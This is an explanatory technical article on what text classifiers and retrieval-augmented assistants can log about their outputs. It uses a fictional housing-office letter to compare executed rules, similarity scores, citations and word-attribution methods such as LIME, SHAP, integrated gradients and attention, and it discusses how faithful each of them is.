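# Recording word influence, similarity scores and decision rules in text classifiers and retrieval-based generative systems

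## What a text system can record about an output

A text classifier sorts pieces of text into fixed categories, such as urgent and routine. A question-answering assistant writes replies, often after searching a store of documents for material to base them on. Public bodies now use both on their correspondence. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a classifier over about 2 million messages a month from people who claim Universal Credit, a welfare payment. The classifier flags messages that may indicate a risk of harm, according to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, a transparency record from October 2025. The Department for Education (DfE) is piloting an assistant that uses the department's own briefing documents to draft replies to outside queries, according to DfE's *Correspondence Drafter* (December 2025).

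When one of these systems gets a case wrong, someone has to reconstruct what happened from what it stored. It may have stored scores for the words that influenced the output, scores for the passages a search returned, or the rules and thresholds that turned scores into actions. These are different kinds of evidence and are easily confused.

In a fictional example, a tenant writes to a housing office: "The heating in our flat has been off for three weeks. I have rung twice. My baby is ill and it is freezing at night." The office uses a classifier to mark letters as urgent or routine and an assistant to draft replies from the office's policies.

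### The letter in the classifier

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (November 2025) describes a service that processes about 25,000 letters and documents a day. It converts handwriting to text, removes personal data, and then passes the text to a neural network that looks for signs of a vulnerable customer. The model's input can therefore differ from the words on the page, so a log should hold the text the model received. DWP deletes that text and gives staff the output and a reference to the scanned image. The deletion protects the customer's privacy, but a later reviewer would have to repeat the conversion and redaction to see the model's input.

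The housing office's classifier splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. "Heating" might stay whole while "freezing" becomes "freez" and "ing". From the tokens, the model calculates a logit, a raw score that can take any value, with higher values indicating "urgent". DWP's message classifier calculates its logit with a logistic regression, which adds a fixed weight for each listed word or phrase it finds in the message. The housing office uses a neural network, which calculates the logit through many layers of arithmetic and gives no word a fixed weight. The tenant's letter gets a logit of 0.9.

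A standard formula turns the logit z into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For z = 0.9 this gives a probability of 0.71. The office's software marks a letter urgent if the probability is at least 0.60, so this letter moves to the top of the duty officer's queue. The threshold is an executed rule, meaning a condition in the system's own code or configuration that the software evaluated and that affected the outcome.

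It takes little storage to record how a classifier got from a text to an action: the text as received, the tokens, the model version, the logit, the probability, the threshold in force that day, the rule and the action. The log should also keep the model's flags separate from any later changes by a person, and DWP does mark the flags that its model applied. In 2024, 15.3% of the messages that the DWP classifier flagged were urgent (its precision), and it flagged 79.7% of the urgent messages (its recall). DWP expects low precision because urgent messages are rare. But most of the flags were false alarms and case managers can remove flags, so a log of only the final flags would not show how often the model had flagged a message wrongly.

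### The letter in the assistant

The drafting assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes RAG as a method in which a retriever finds relevant documents and a generator, typically a large language model, uses them to write its output.

Before any letter arrives, the office has split its policies into passages of a few sentences that the system can retrieve individually. A model has turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places related texts close together. When the duty officer pastes in the tenant's letter, the assistant condenses it to a query ("heating off three weeks, baby ill, repair time"), computes the query's embedding and searches for the nearest passages. The search component gives each one a similarity score, an estimate of how well it matches the query. A second model, the reranker, then rescores the few passages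 found, and those it scores at 0.50 or higher go into the prompt.

| Passage | Content | Similarity score | Reranker score | In the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs 4.5 | Routine heating repairs take up to 20 working days | 0.84 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Repairs 4.2 | An engineer attends within 24 hours if heating fails completely and a child under five lives in the home | 0.81 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Winter support 2.1 | The office lends two electric heaters to tenants aged 65 or over | 0.79 | 0.55 | Yes |
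| Complaints 1.3 | How to complain about a late repair | 0.77 | 0.21 | No |

The search ranked the routine-repairs passage first, but the reranker moved the emergency passage above it. A log with a single "relevance" column would not preserve both rankings.

The language model now receives the office's standing instructions, the letter and three passages. Its draft reply promises that an engineer will visit within 24 hours, citing Repairs 4.2, and that the office will lend the family two electric heaters, citing Winter support 2.1. The heater promise is wrong because the heaters are for tenants aged 65 and over. The draft still passes two automatic checks, which test whether every sentence has a citation and whether every cited passage was in the prompt. At this stage, DfE's pilot also has a fixed apology for queries that fall outside the briefing documents, and a member of staff reviews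 every draft. The system can log all of this, including the query, the model versions, the prompt, the draft, the check results and the officer's edits.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own running, has already defined shared names for many of these fields in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. There are separate fields for the model a program requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that produced the response, such as the dated version "gpt-4-0613". Other fields hold settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and the seed, a number that makes a repeat of the same output more likely but does not guarantee it. Recording the text of prompts and outputs is opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that this text is likely to include personal data. An office that accepted the defaults could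 therefore have a record of each call but no copy of the letter or the draft.

For the search step, OpenTelemetry provides fields for the query text and the documents found. The sample entry records document identifiers and scores but not the wording, which is enough only while the office keeps old versions of its policies. In DfE's published record, one field lists five briefing packs as the tool's source documents, another lists four, and only school admissions appears in both. Anyone who wanted to know which documents the tool used for a particular draft would need that draft's log.

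### Observed events, estimates and self-statements

Most of the entries named so far are observed events. The similarity score of 0.84, the passage identifiers, the probability of 0.71 and the rule that compared it with 0.60 all existed inside the system as it ran, so the system can log them by copying them.

An influence score, called an attribution score in the research literature, is an estimate of how much a word or passage changed the output. The housing office's neural network doesn't compute this score when it classifies a letter, so someone has to calculate it separately. One method uses gradients, which measure how steeply the logit responds to tiny changes in the input. Another is ablation, which removes or masks part of the input to see how the output changes. If the office masks "for three weeks" in the tenant's letter and the logit falls from 0.9 to −0.2, the phrase gets a score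 of 1.1. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define a token's score as this kind of difference between two logits. They add that the difference is meaningful only if the model has been exposed to inputs with such gaps before, because otherwise the model is extrapolating.

The same idea works for text in a prompt. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deleted random selections of sentences, measured how probable the original answer remained, and fitted a simple linear model to the results to score each sentence. In one example, 32 such runs were enough to score 98 sentences. Such scores depend on what the analyst deleted, what replaced it and how well the linear model fits, so a log should store the method along with the score.

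A citation is a self-statement, because the language model writes it in the same way as the rest of the draft. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, class citations that a model generates along with its answer as a form of self-explanation. The log can show exactly which citation the model wrote, but the citation may misdescribe what the model used. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, pasted four words of a model's answer into a passage that the model had not cited for it. The small model they tested then moved its citation to that passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set drawn from the web.

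A label can also be mistaken for a reason. DWP's letter scanner gives a "rationale" for each customer it flags, but this is another classifier output, a theme from a fixed list, such as mental health. It shows staff the topic but not which words led to the flag.

Observed events can be recorded exactly and still not explain why the system produced its output. The executed rule fully explains one step, since the letter became urgent because 0.71 is above 0.60, but nothing in that entry explains the 0.71. The assistant's log leaves more unexplained. The search computed its similarity scores before the language model started writing, so they cannot describe what the model did with the passages. The log proves that Winter support 2.1 was in the prompt and that the heater promise passed both checks. But the logged events would be the same if the model had misread the age limit, or if it had written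 the promise from parametric knowledge (what it learned in training and can state without any retrieved passage) and then cited whatever passage looked closest.

Even DWP's logistic regression has this limit, although each word's contribution is simply its weight and needs no estimating. The weights come from past messages that support agents had flagged by hand, and the agents flagged only messages with particular key words. DWP warns that urgent messages without those words may count as non-urgent in the training data. A reviewer could reproduce such a message's low score exactly and find nothing in the log about how agents had flagged past messages.

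### Faithfulness and plausibility

Influence scores and citations are used to describe what a model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of such explanations that much earlier work had conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model did to reach its output.

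Suppose the office's screen highlights "baby" and "ill" in the tenant's letter, but masking "my baby is ill" lowers the logit only from 0.9 to 0.7. The letter stays urgent, and "for three weeks", which the screen did not highlight, mattered far more. The highlighting is then unfaithful, even though any housing officer would find it plausible. The officer would believe that the classifier responds to mentions of sick children, and would not expect it to send a letter about a sick baby and one day without heating to the routine queue.

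Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove this either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

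Madsen and colleagues turn the definition into two testable conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, how changing the input affects the output, and the changes must be of a kind included in the model's training. They argue that explanations added to a finished model guarantee neither condition, and they trained their own model, Steerling-8B, to meet both. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned against accepting claims of built-in interpretability without the tests applied to other methods. They also doubt that any method will be perfectly faithful, and prefer to ask how faithful it is for a given model, task or kind of input. In the housing office, scores that are faithful for short letters about repairs might not be for long letters about rent arrears.

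### Contributive and corroborative attribution

A sentence in the draft can be attributed to a source in two senses. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to generate the sentence, while corroborative attribution identifies sources that support it, whether or not the model used them. The terms come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which limits contributive attribution to training data and tests for it by comparing the model with one trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the terms to material in a prompt, where the test takes far less computation because it involves removing the material and running the same model again.

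Any source that supports the promise of an engineer within 24 hours can corroborate it. Repairs 4.2 does, and so would the same commitment in the tenants' handbook, even if the handbook is not in the search index and the model never received it. Worledge and colleagues point out that corroborating sources do not depend on the model, and would be the same if a different model had produced the same words. Support can mean a word-for-word match, a fair paraphrase or a statement that follows logically from the source, so a log of the check should record which standard was used.

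A search for corroboration of the heater promise finds nothing, so the officer learns that the promise is unsafe but not where it came from. A contributive test, in which the office reruns the prompt without Winter support 2.1, can help find the source. If the promise disappears, the passage contributed to it, and the office might try putting the age limit first. If the promise remains, it probably came from parametric knowledge or something else in the prompt, and rewording the passage is unlikely to help.

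Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it. The heater citation is not faithful even if Winter support 2.1 caused the promise, because the passage does not support it. Repairs 4.2 does support the statement that cites it, but the model might have written 24 hours anyway, since that is a common target for emergency repairs. Someone would have to rerun the draft without the passage to check whether it affected the statement.

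## How word influence is calculated in a text classifier

A linear classifier, such as DWP's logistic regression, needs no separate calculation of word influence. Suppose the housing office also has one, which sorts the messages that arrive through a web form. The tenant uses the form to send a short message: "Please help. Heating off for weeks, baby ill." The classifier starts from its bias of −1.6, which is the logit of a message with none of the words on its list. It then adds the weights of the listed words:

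−1.6 + 0.9 (heating) + 0.8 (baby) + 1.2 (ill) + 0.3 (weeks) − 0.2 (please) = 1.4

A logit of 1.4 gives a probability of 0.80. The office set the threshold for web messages at 0.70, so the classifier marks this one as urgent. Since the logit is a plain sum, subtracting a word's weight from it shows exactly what the classifier would have done without that word.

| Word removed | Contribution | Logit without it | Probability without it | Result |
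|---|---|---|---|---|
| heating | +0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 | Routine |
| baby | +0.8 | 0.6 | 0.65 | Routine |
| ill | +1.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Routine |
| weeks | +0.3 | 1.1 | 0.75 | Urgent |
| please | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.83 | Urgent |

A probability of 0.70 corresponds to a logit of 0.85, so the message clears the threshold by 0.55. Removing a single word reverses the decision only if that word adds more than 0.55, which is true of "ill" but not of "weeks". A reviewer therefore needs both the threshold and the word scores to see which words the decision depended on.

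The contributions add up as logits but not as probabilities. Removing "ill" lowers the probability by 0.25 and removing "weeks" lowers it by 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 0.33 rather than 0.30. A stored score is therefore ambiguous unless the record includes its scale.

Even in a linear classifier, a word's contribution depends on what the message is compared with. The table compares it with the same message minus one word. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a formula that compares it with the average message, multiplying the weight by the difference between the word's value in this message and its average value. If 40% of web messages mention heating, the contribution of "heating" falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. Both values are exact for the same classifier.

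### Removing one word at a time

In a neural network, the effect of "ill" depends on the words around it, so it has to be estimated from how the network behaves. The most direct method is leave-one-out ablation, which means running the classifier on the whole text, running it again with each word removed in turn, and recording how far the logit falls each time. For the tenant's 25-word letter, this takes 26 runs. The method works on any classifier that returns a score, including one that a supplier hosts and doesn't let users inspect.

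Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used this approach on classifiers that judged the sentiment of film reviews. They measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that label. Some words, such as "bonehead" in a favourable line about "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", had negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. These scores help identify words that mislead a model, but calculating them requires knowing the correct label. Nobody has established whether the tenant's letter is urgent when it arrives, so the office must choose which class to score. The record must name that class, because a word that counts towards "urgent" counts against "routine".

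Li and colleagues also trained a program to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. This set may be closer to what a tenant contesting a decision would want to know, because a list of 25 scores doesn't show which words together were decisive.

An analyst can "remove" a word by deleting it, so that the neighbouring words close up, or by replacing it with something else. This choice can change the score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces each token in turn with the padding token, a filler normally used to bring texts up to the same length.

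Leave-one-out also misses words that duplicate each other. Suppose a letter mentions both "no heating" and "broken boiler", and either phrase is enough for the classifier to label it urgent. Removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so both phrases get a score of zero. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) describes the general case, in which two inputs play an identical and critical role but the model needs only one of them.

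### Fitting a simple model to many altered texts

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes many words at once and works out their separate effects afterwards. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier without access to its internals. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what the standard software does with a text:

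1. It picks a random number of distinct words and removes that many at random. If a word occurs more than once, every occurrence goes.
2. It runs the classifier on the shortened text and records the probability.
3. It repeats this, 5,000 times by default.
4. It gives each shortened text a weight, which is smaller the more words are missing.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the probability from which words were present. The coefficients of that model are the word scores.

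A setting called the bandwidth controls how quickly the weights fall as words are removed. At the default, a version of the letter missing half its words counts about half as much as the full letter, and one missing nine-tenths counts about 2% as much. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a narrow bandwidth and a positive score at the default, so two analysts using different bandwidths could disagree about whether the word counted for or against the label.

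Mardaoui and Garreau's analysis also gives some reason to trust LIME. When they applied it to linear models, each word's score was close to its weight multiplied by its value in the input, which is the correct score for such a model. Neural networks have no equivalent correct score to compare with. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if a classifier is far from linear even for texts close to the original, there may be no faithful linear summary of it. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the altered texts and showing the result to the user. An office could store this result with the scores.

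Because LIME samples at random, a second run can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this variation, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the scores stabilize as the number of samples grows, although their guarantee becomes weak for texts with many distinct words. An office should therefore repeat the calculation for long letters and compare the scores.

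LIME scores can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A housing classifier could similarly come to rely on an advice charity's letterhead, and its accuracy on past letters would not reveal the problem.

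### Sharing the score between words

The phrase "not bad" shows why word scores from different methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives these scores:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

Leave-one-out removes each word in turn from the full phrase and measures how far the score falls. Without "not", the score falls from 1 to −2, so "not" gets an influence of 3. Without "bad", it falls from 1 to −1, so "bad" gets 2. The two influences add up to 5, although the full phrase scores only 1.

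The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In a text classifier, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words. In the phrase "not bad", adding "not" changes the score by −1 if it comes first and by +3 if it comes after "bad", so its value is 1. Adding "bad" changes the score by −2 if it comes first and by +2 if it comes second, so its value is 0. The two values add up to 1, the score of the phrase.

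Leave-one-out measures how much the classifier's output for the whole phrase changes when one word is removed, so it shows whether a decision would have stood without that word. The Shapley value divides the difference in output between the whole phrase and an empty text among the words, which suits an auditor who wants scores that add up to the output. The Shapley value for "bad" is 0 because the word's effects in the two orders cancelled out, not because the classifier ignored it.

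*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) draws the same distinction with two words that duplicate each other. The score is 2 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives each word 0, while the Shapley value gives each word 1.

For a text of n words, the Shapley value of word i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that does not include i, and |S| is the number of words in the set. v(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in S are present. The second bracket is the change in score from adding word i to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i. An exact calculation requires scoring every possible subset, which for the tenant's 25 words means 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, runs of the classifier.

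Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a set of methods for approximating Shapley values. They proved that, when an output is explained as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

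Kernel SHAP approximates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to altered texts, as LIME does, but with different weights. Texts that keep very few or nearly all of their words get the most weight, and the fitted model must match the classifier exactly on the empty text and the full one. The regression then gives the exact Shapley values if it uses every subset of the words, or an estimate if it uses only a sample. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. Deep SHAP runs faster by using a neural network's internals, but it approximates the values by treating the input features as independent and the network as linear.

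Every version also needs a rule for handling absent words. Lundberg and Lee define the score of a partial text as the average output over the possible missing parts, given the parts that remain. That average is hard to compute, so in practice the software either fills the gaps from a background set of other texts, treating the missing words as independent of the remaining ones, or uses a single reference value. The background set affects a word's influence for the same reason the average message did in the linear classifier. For example, "heating" will usually receive less credit against a background of repair letters than against one that also includes rent queries.

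### Using gradients

A gradient method directly measures how sensitive the network's output is to its input. Gradient times input takes the slope of the logit with respect to each number in a token's embedding, multiplies each slope by that number, and adds up the products to get the token's score. Scoring every token takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the letter is. The analyst needs access to the network's internals, which a supplier's online service may not provide.

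Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, list other ways to reduce a token's gradient to a single number, including taking its average or its overall size. They note that these methods can give contradictory results. The overall size is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word counted for or against the label. A log entry labelled only "gradient score" is too vague because it doesn't identify the method used.

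Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient method assigns the input no influence, even though the output would be 0 if the input were 0. Similarly, every word in a letter with overwhelming signs of urgency could score close to zero.

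Their remedy, integrated gradients, measures the slope all the way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information. For each number xᵢ in the input, with baseline value x′ᵢ and network output F, the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real text. The integral is the average slope along that line. In the small example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. Each number in a token's embedding gets its own score, and *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) adds these up to get one score for the token.

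Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means the scores add up to the output for the text minus the output for the baseline. If the tenant's letter has a logit of 0.9 and the baseline has a logit of −1.5, the scores should total 2.4. Software approximates the integral by measuring the slope at a number of points, so the total will be slightly off. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check the total and add points if it is too far off.

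This check can reveal a poor approximation but not a poor baseline, because the scores add up for any baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline for which the model's output is near zero and, for text, an embedding of all zeros. Later work has tried the padding token and the mask token, which some models are trained to treat as a hidden word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output for texts made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens. At lengths of 25, 50 and 100 tokens, the output was between 0.05 and 0.08 for the mask token and between 0.69 and 1.12 for the padding token. For a single token, both gave about 1.4, so even the mask token was not neutral for very short texts.

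*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) also prefers the mask token, but for a conflicting reason. It argues that the padding token's embedding is untrained and could lie close to a real word, whereas *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* suggests that training may have altered the embedding. Either could be true of a given model, so it is safer to measure the output at the baseline than to assume the baseline is neutral. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds that autoregressive models, which predict the next token in a text, have no trained mask token and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Even so, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses an all-padding baseline.

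A few settings produce many versions of integrated gradients. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested eight, combining probabilities or logits, a zero or mask baseline, and 100 or 1,000 steps. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves the tokens that mark the start and end of a text unchanged in the baseline, so they get no credit. It also describes the sequential variant, in which each word's baseline is the full text with only that word masked. This is closer to what leave-one-out measures, but it needs a separate path for every word.

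Mathematical proofs do not settle which method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because it alone determines the result, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients are unique. The paper's own results single out integrated gradients only for someone who accepts one of several lists of conditions. An office has to decide which question it wants answered before choosing a method, and then test the scores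 on its own classifier.

### Attention weights

Most current neural text classifiers are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network computes weights that control how much information it takes from every other token. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The classifier computes them whenever it runs, so a system that can read them can log them without extra calculation, and they appear to show which words are important.

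Turning attention weights into one score per word requires several choices. Each layer of a transformer computes attention in many parallel components called heads. Lopardo and colleagues note that two common ways to combine the heads, taking the average or the maximum, can give very different results. They use only the attention from a special token that represents the whole text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* instead averages the attention that a token receives from all the others.

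Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether a word counts for or against a label. In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, all the methods they compared marked "questionable" as highly significant in a review, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive rating. Only attention ranked "popular" highest. In a housing letter, attention could highlight "please" as strongly as "ill", even though "please" lowers the logit and "ill" raises it.

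Attention weights also describe only one step of the calculation. A later layer can cancel the information a token supplied without lowering that token's attention weight. Lopardo and colleagues prove this for a single-layer network, where gradient and LIME scores take the last step into account. They caution that their formulas may not apply to deeper networks.

Experiments on trained classifiers also suggest that attention weights are unreliable measures of word influence, though researchers dispute how unreliable. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that attention often did not correlate with gradient scores, and that very different attention weights could produce an equivalent prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the experiments changed the attention weights separately from the rest of the network, although the two had been trained together. They argued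 that the results did not rule out attention as one possible explanation. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested the effect of changing attention weights in trained classifiers and concluded that the weights are only noisy predictors of importance. An office may have reason to log attention weights, since they accurately record part of the classifier's computation, but it should not label them as word influence unless tests on that classifier support the label.

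| Method | Access needed | Runs for a 25-word letter | Settings that change the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Output scores | 26 | What replaces the word; class and scale |
| LIME | Output scores | 5,000 by default | Number of samples, random seed, bandwidth, number of words shown |
| Shapley values | Output scores | 33.5 million if exact; far fewer with sampling | Meaning of an absent word, background texts, number of samples |
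| Gradient times input | Network internals | 1 forwards and 1 backwards | Class; logit or probability |
| Integrated gradients | Network internals | Usually 20 to 300 forwards and backwards | Baseline, number of steps; logit or probability |
| Attention weights | Network internals | None beyond the original run | Choice of layers and heads; average or maximum |

### From token scores to a stored record

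Gradient and attention methods score tokens, which can be smaller than the words people read. Suppose integrated gradients give "freez" +0.50 and "ing" −0.10 in the tenant's letter, while "weeks", a single token, gets +0.45. Someone has to choose how to combine the two scores for "freezing" before it can be compared with "weeks".

Published work uses at least three rules to combine token scores into a word score. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds them, which gives "freezing" 0.40 and keeps the total unchanged. *More Than Words* (2021) takes the average, giving 0.20. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum, giving 0.50. "Freezing" ranks above "weeks" under the maximum and below it under the other two. The sum is the natural choice for methods whose scores add up to the output, but a log should keep the token scores whichever rule the screen uses. According to *DePass* (2025),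 a high score on one token may show what triggered the model's memory of the whole word.

Rescaling can lose information too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* divides each score by the sum of the scores' absolute values to compare methods. In the web message, the absolute contributions add up to 3.4, so "ill" would become 0.35. A message whose words each contributed a tenth as much would get the same rescaled scores, so a reviewer could not tell from them whether removing "ill" would have changed the decision.

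Amazon SageMaker Autopilot, a service that trains and compares candidate models, produces a file of token scores for text classifiers. AWS's *Explainability report* describes the file as suitable for auditing and meeting regulatory requirements. Each entry contains the text, the predicted label, the label's probability and a score for each token. In the sample entry, the model labels "It was a fantastic movie!" strongly positive with a probability of 0.998. "Fantastic" scores 0.675, "movie!" 0.416, "a" −0.216, "was" −0.022 and "It" 0.

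The documentation lists integrated gradients as the method, but the entry has no field for the baseline, the number of steps or the software version. The five scores add up to 0.852. If they explain the probability, completeness implies that the baseline had a probability of about 0.15, but if they explain a logit, the baseline's output could have any value. The entry doesn't give the scale, so a reader cannot do the check that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The report covers the validation examples used to assess the model, not the live cases that someone might later contest.

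The housing office could store enough for that check in a few fields:

| Field | Entry for the tenant's letter |
|---|---|
| Method | Integrated gradients, library version 2.3, 200 steps |
| Model | Classifier version 7 and its tokeniser |
| Target | Logit for "urgent" |
| Output | 0.9 |
| Baseline | Every word replaced by the mask token; logit −1.5 |
| Token scores | "freez" +0.50, "ing" −0.10, "weeks" +0.45, and so on; total 2.38 |
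| Merging rule | Sum of the pieces |

The scores should total 2.4, and 2.38 is close enough. For LIME or Kernel SHAP, the office would store the number of samples, the random seed and any background texts instead of the steps and the baseline. These records are needed to repeat the calculation, but they don't show that the scores are faithful, which takes separate tests on the classifier.

### Classifiers that add up readable features

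An office can avoid estimating contributions if it makes the final decision with a linear classifier. Lists of words and phrases are weak inputs for such a classifier because they miss context. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues looked for better inputs inside a neural network in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Their classifiers judge whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. People already use such detectors to check student essays and job applications.

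A neural network processing a text produces a long list of internal numbers for each token. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that converts this list into a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero, then approximately rebuilds the original list from it. Its training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and too many non-zero entries in the longer one. Each entry in the longer list is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or a punctuation habit.

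Dugan and colleagues attached sparse autoencoders to four layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, giving 16,384 features per layer. For each text, they kept each feature's highest value on any token. They trained a logistic regression on these values, with a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and aimed for 30 to 100 active features in a typical document.

The resulting classifier works like the one on the housing office's web form. Each feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight, and the logit is the sum of the contributions and the bias. The log can copy these values directly because the classifier computes its decision from them.

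This design did not make the detector less accurate on unfamiliar text. Dugan and colleagues compared detectors by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. A version of Gemma trained directly as a detector scored 98.0 on texts like its training data but 75.2 on a harder test set. A feature-based classifier built on the ordinary Gemma, with autoencoders adjusted to the kind of text in question, scored 91.0 and 92.2. Its contributions do not explain the trained detector's decisions, because it was not derived from that detector. When Dugan and colleagues built features from the trained detector itself, the resulting classifier scored 75.4 on the harder set, about the same as the trained detector.

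The names of the features are much less certain than their contributions. Another language model wrote each name from ten text samples that activated the feature to different degrees. The same model then used the name to predict how strongly 50 other documents would activate the feature. The name's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and the main readable versions of the classifier use only features with a score above 0.7.

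A feature's name can get a high score and still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears elsewhere in the data, the name "the word Tom" will get a perfect score. In an informal check with search patterns, they found near-perfect names for roughly half of the features they examined. The names for the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

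They also tested the names by having a language model rewrite documents to remove only what a feature's name described. If the name is right, the logit should change by about as much as the feature had contributed. Across features, the correlation between the change and the contribution was between 0.69 and 0.81 on academic peer reviews. On a more varied collection of texts it was between 0.36 and 0.62, so the names there are a poor guide to the effect of a rewrite. The rewrites also changed features they were not aimed at, so the names alone may not explain a weak correlation.

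Even so, the names help people examine the detector. On the peer reviews, one feature that counted towards AI authorship responds to double colons after bold headings. It appeared in 11 reviews by people and 54,293 by GPT-4o. Another feature counts towards human authorship when a sentence starts with "I". A university might reasonably refuse to accuse a student over punctuation, and with this design it could remove the feature and retrain the final classifier. Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that it is up to the people who run the detector to decide whether formatting is a fair clue.

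If the housing office built its classifier this way, a feature named "mentions a sick child" might add 0.6 to the tenant's logit. The log should hold the feature's number, value and weight, with the name and the name's score in separate fields. If the office later discovered that the feature also responds to sick pets, it could correct the name, and the recorded contribution of 0.6 would still be right.

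## How to test whether word scores describe the model

Researchers usually test whether a method's word scores are faithful by changing texts according to the scores, rerunning the classifier and measuring the effect.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

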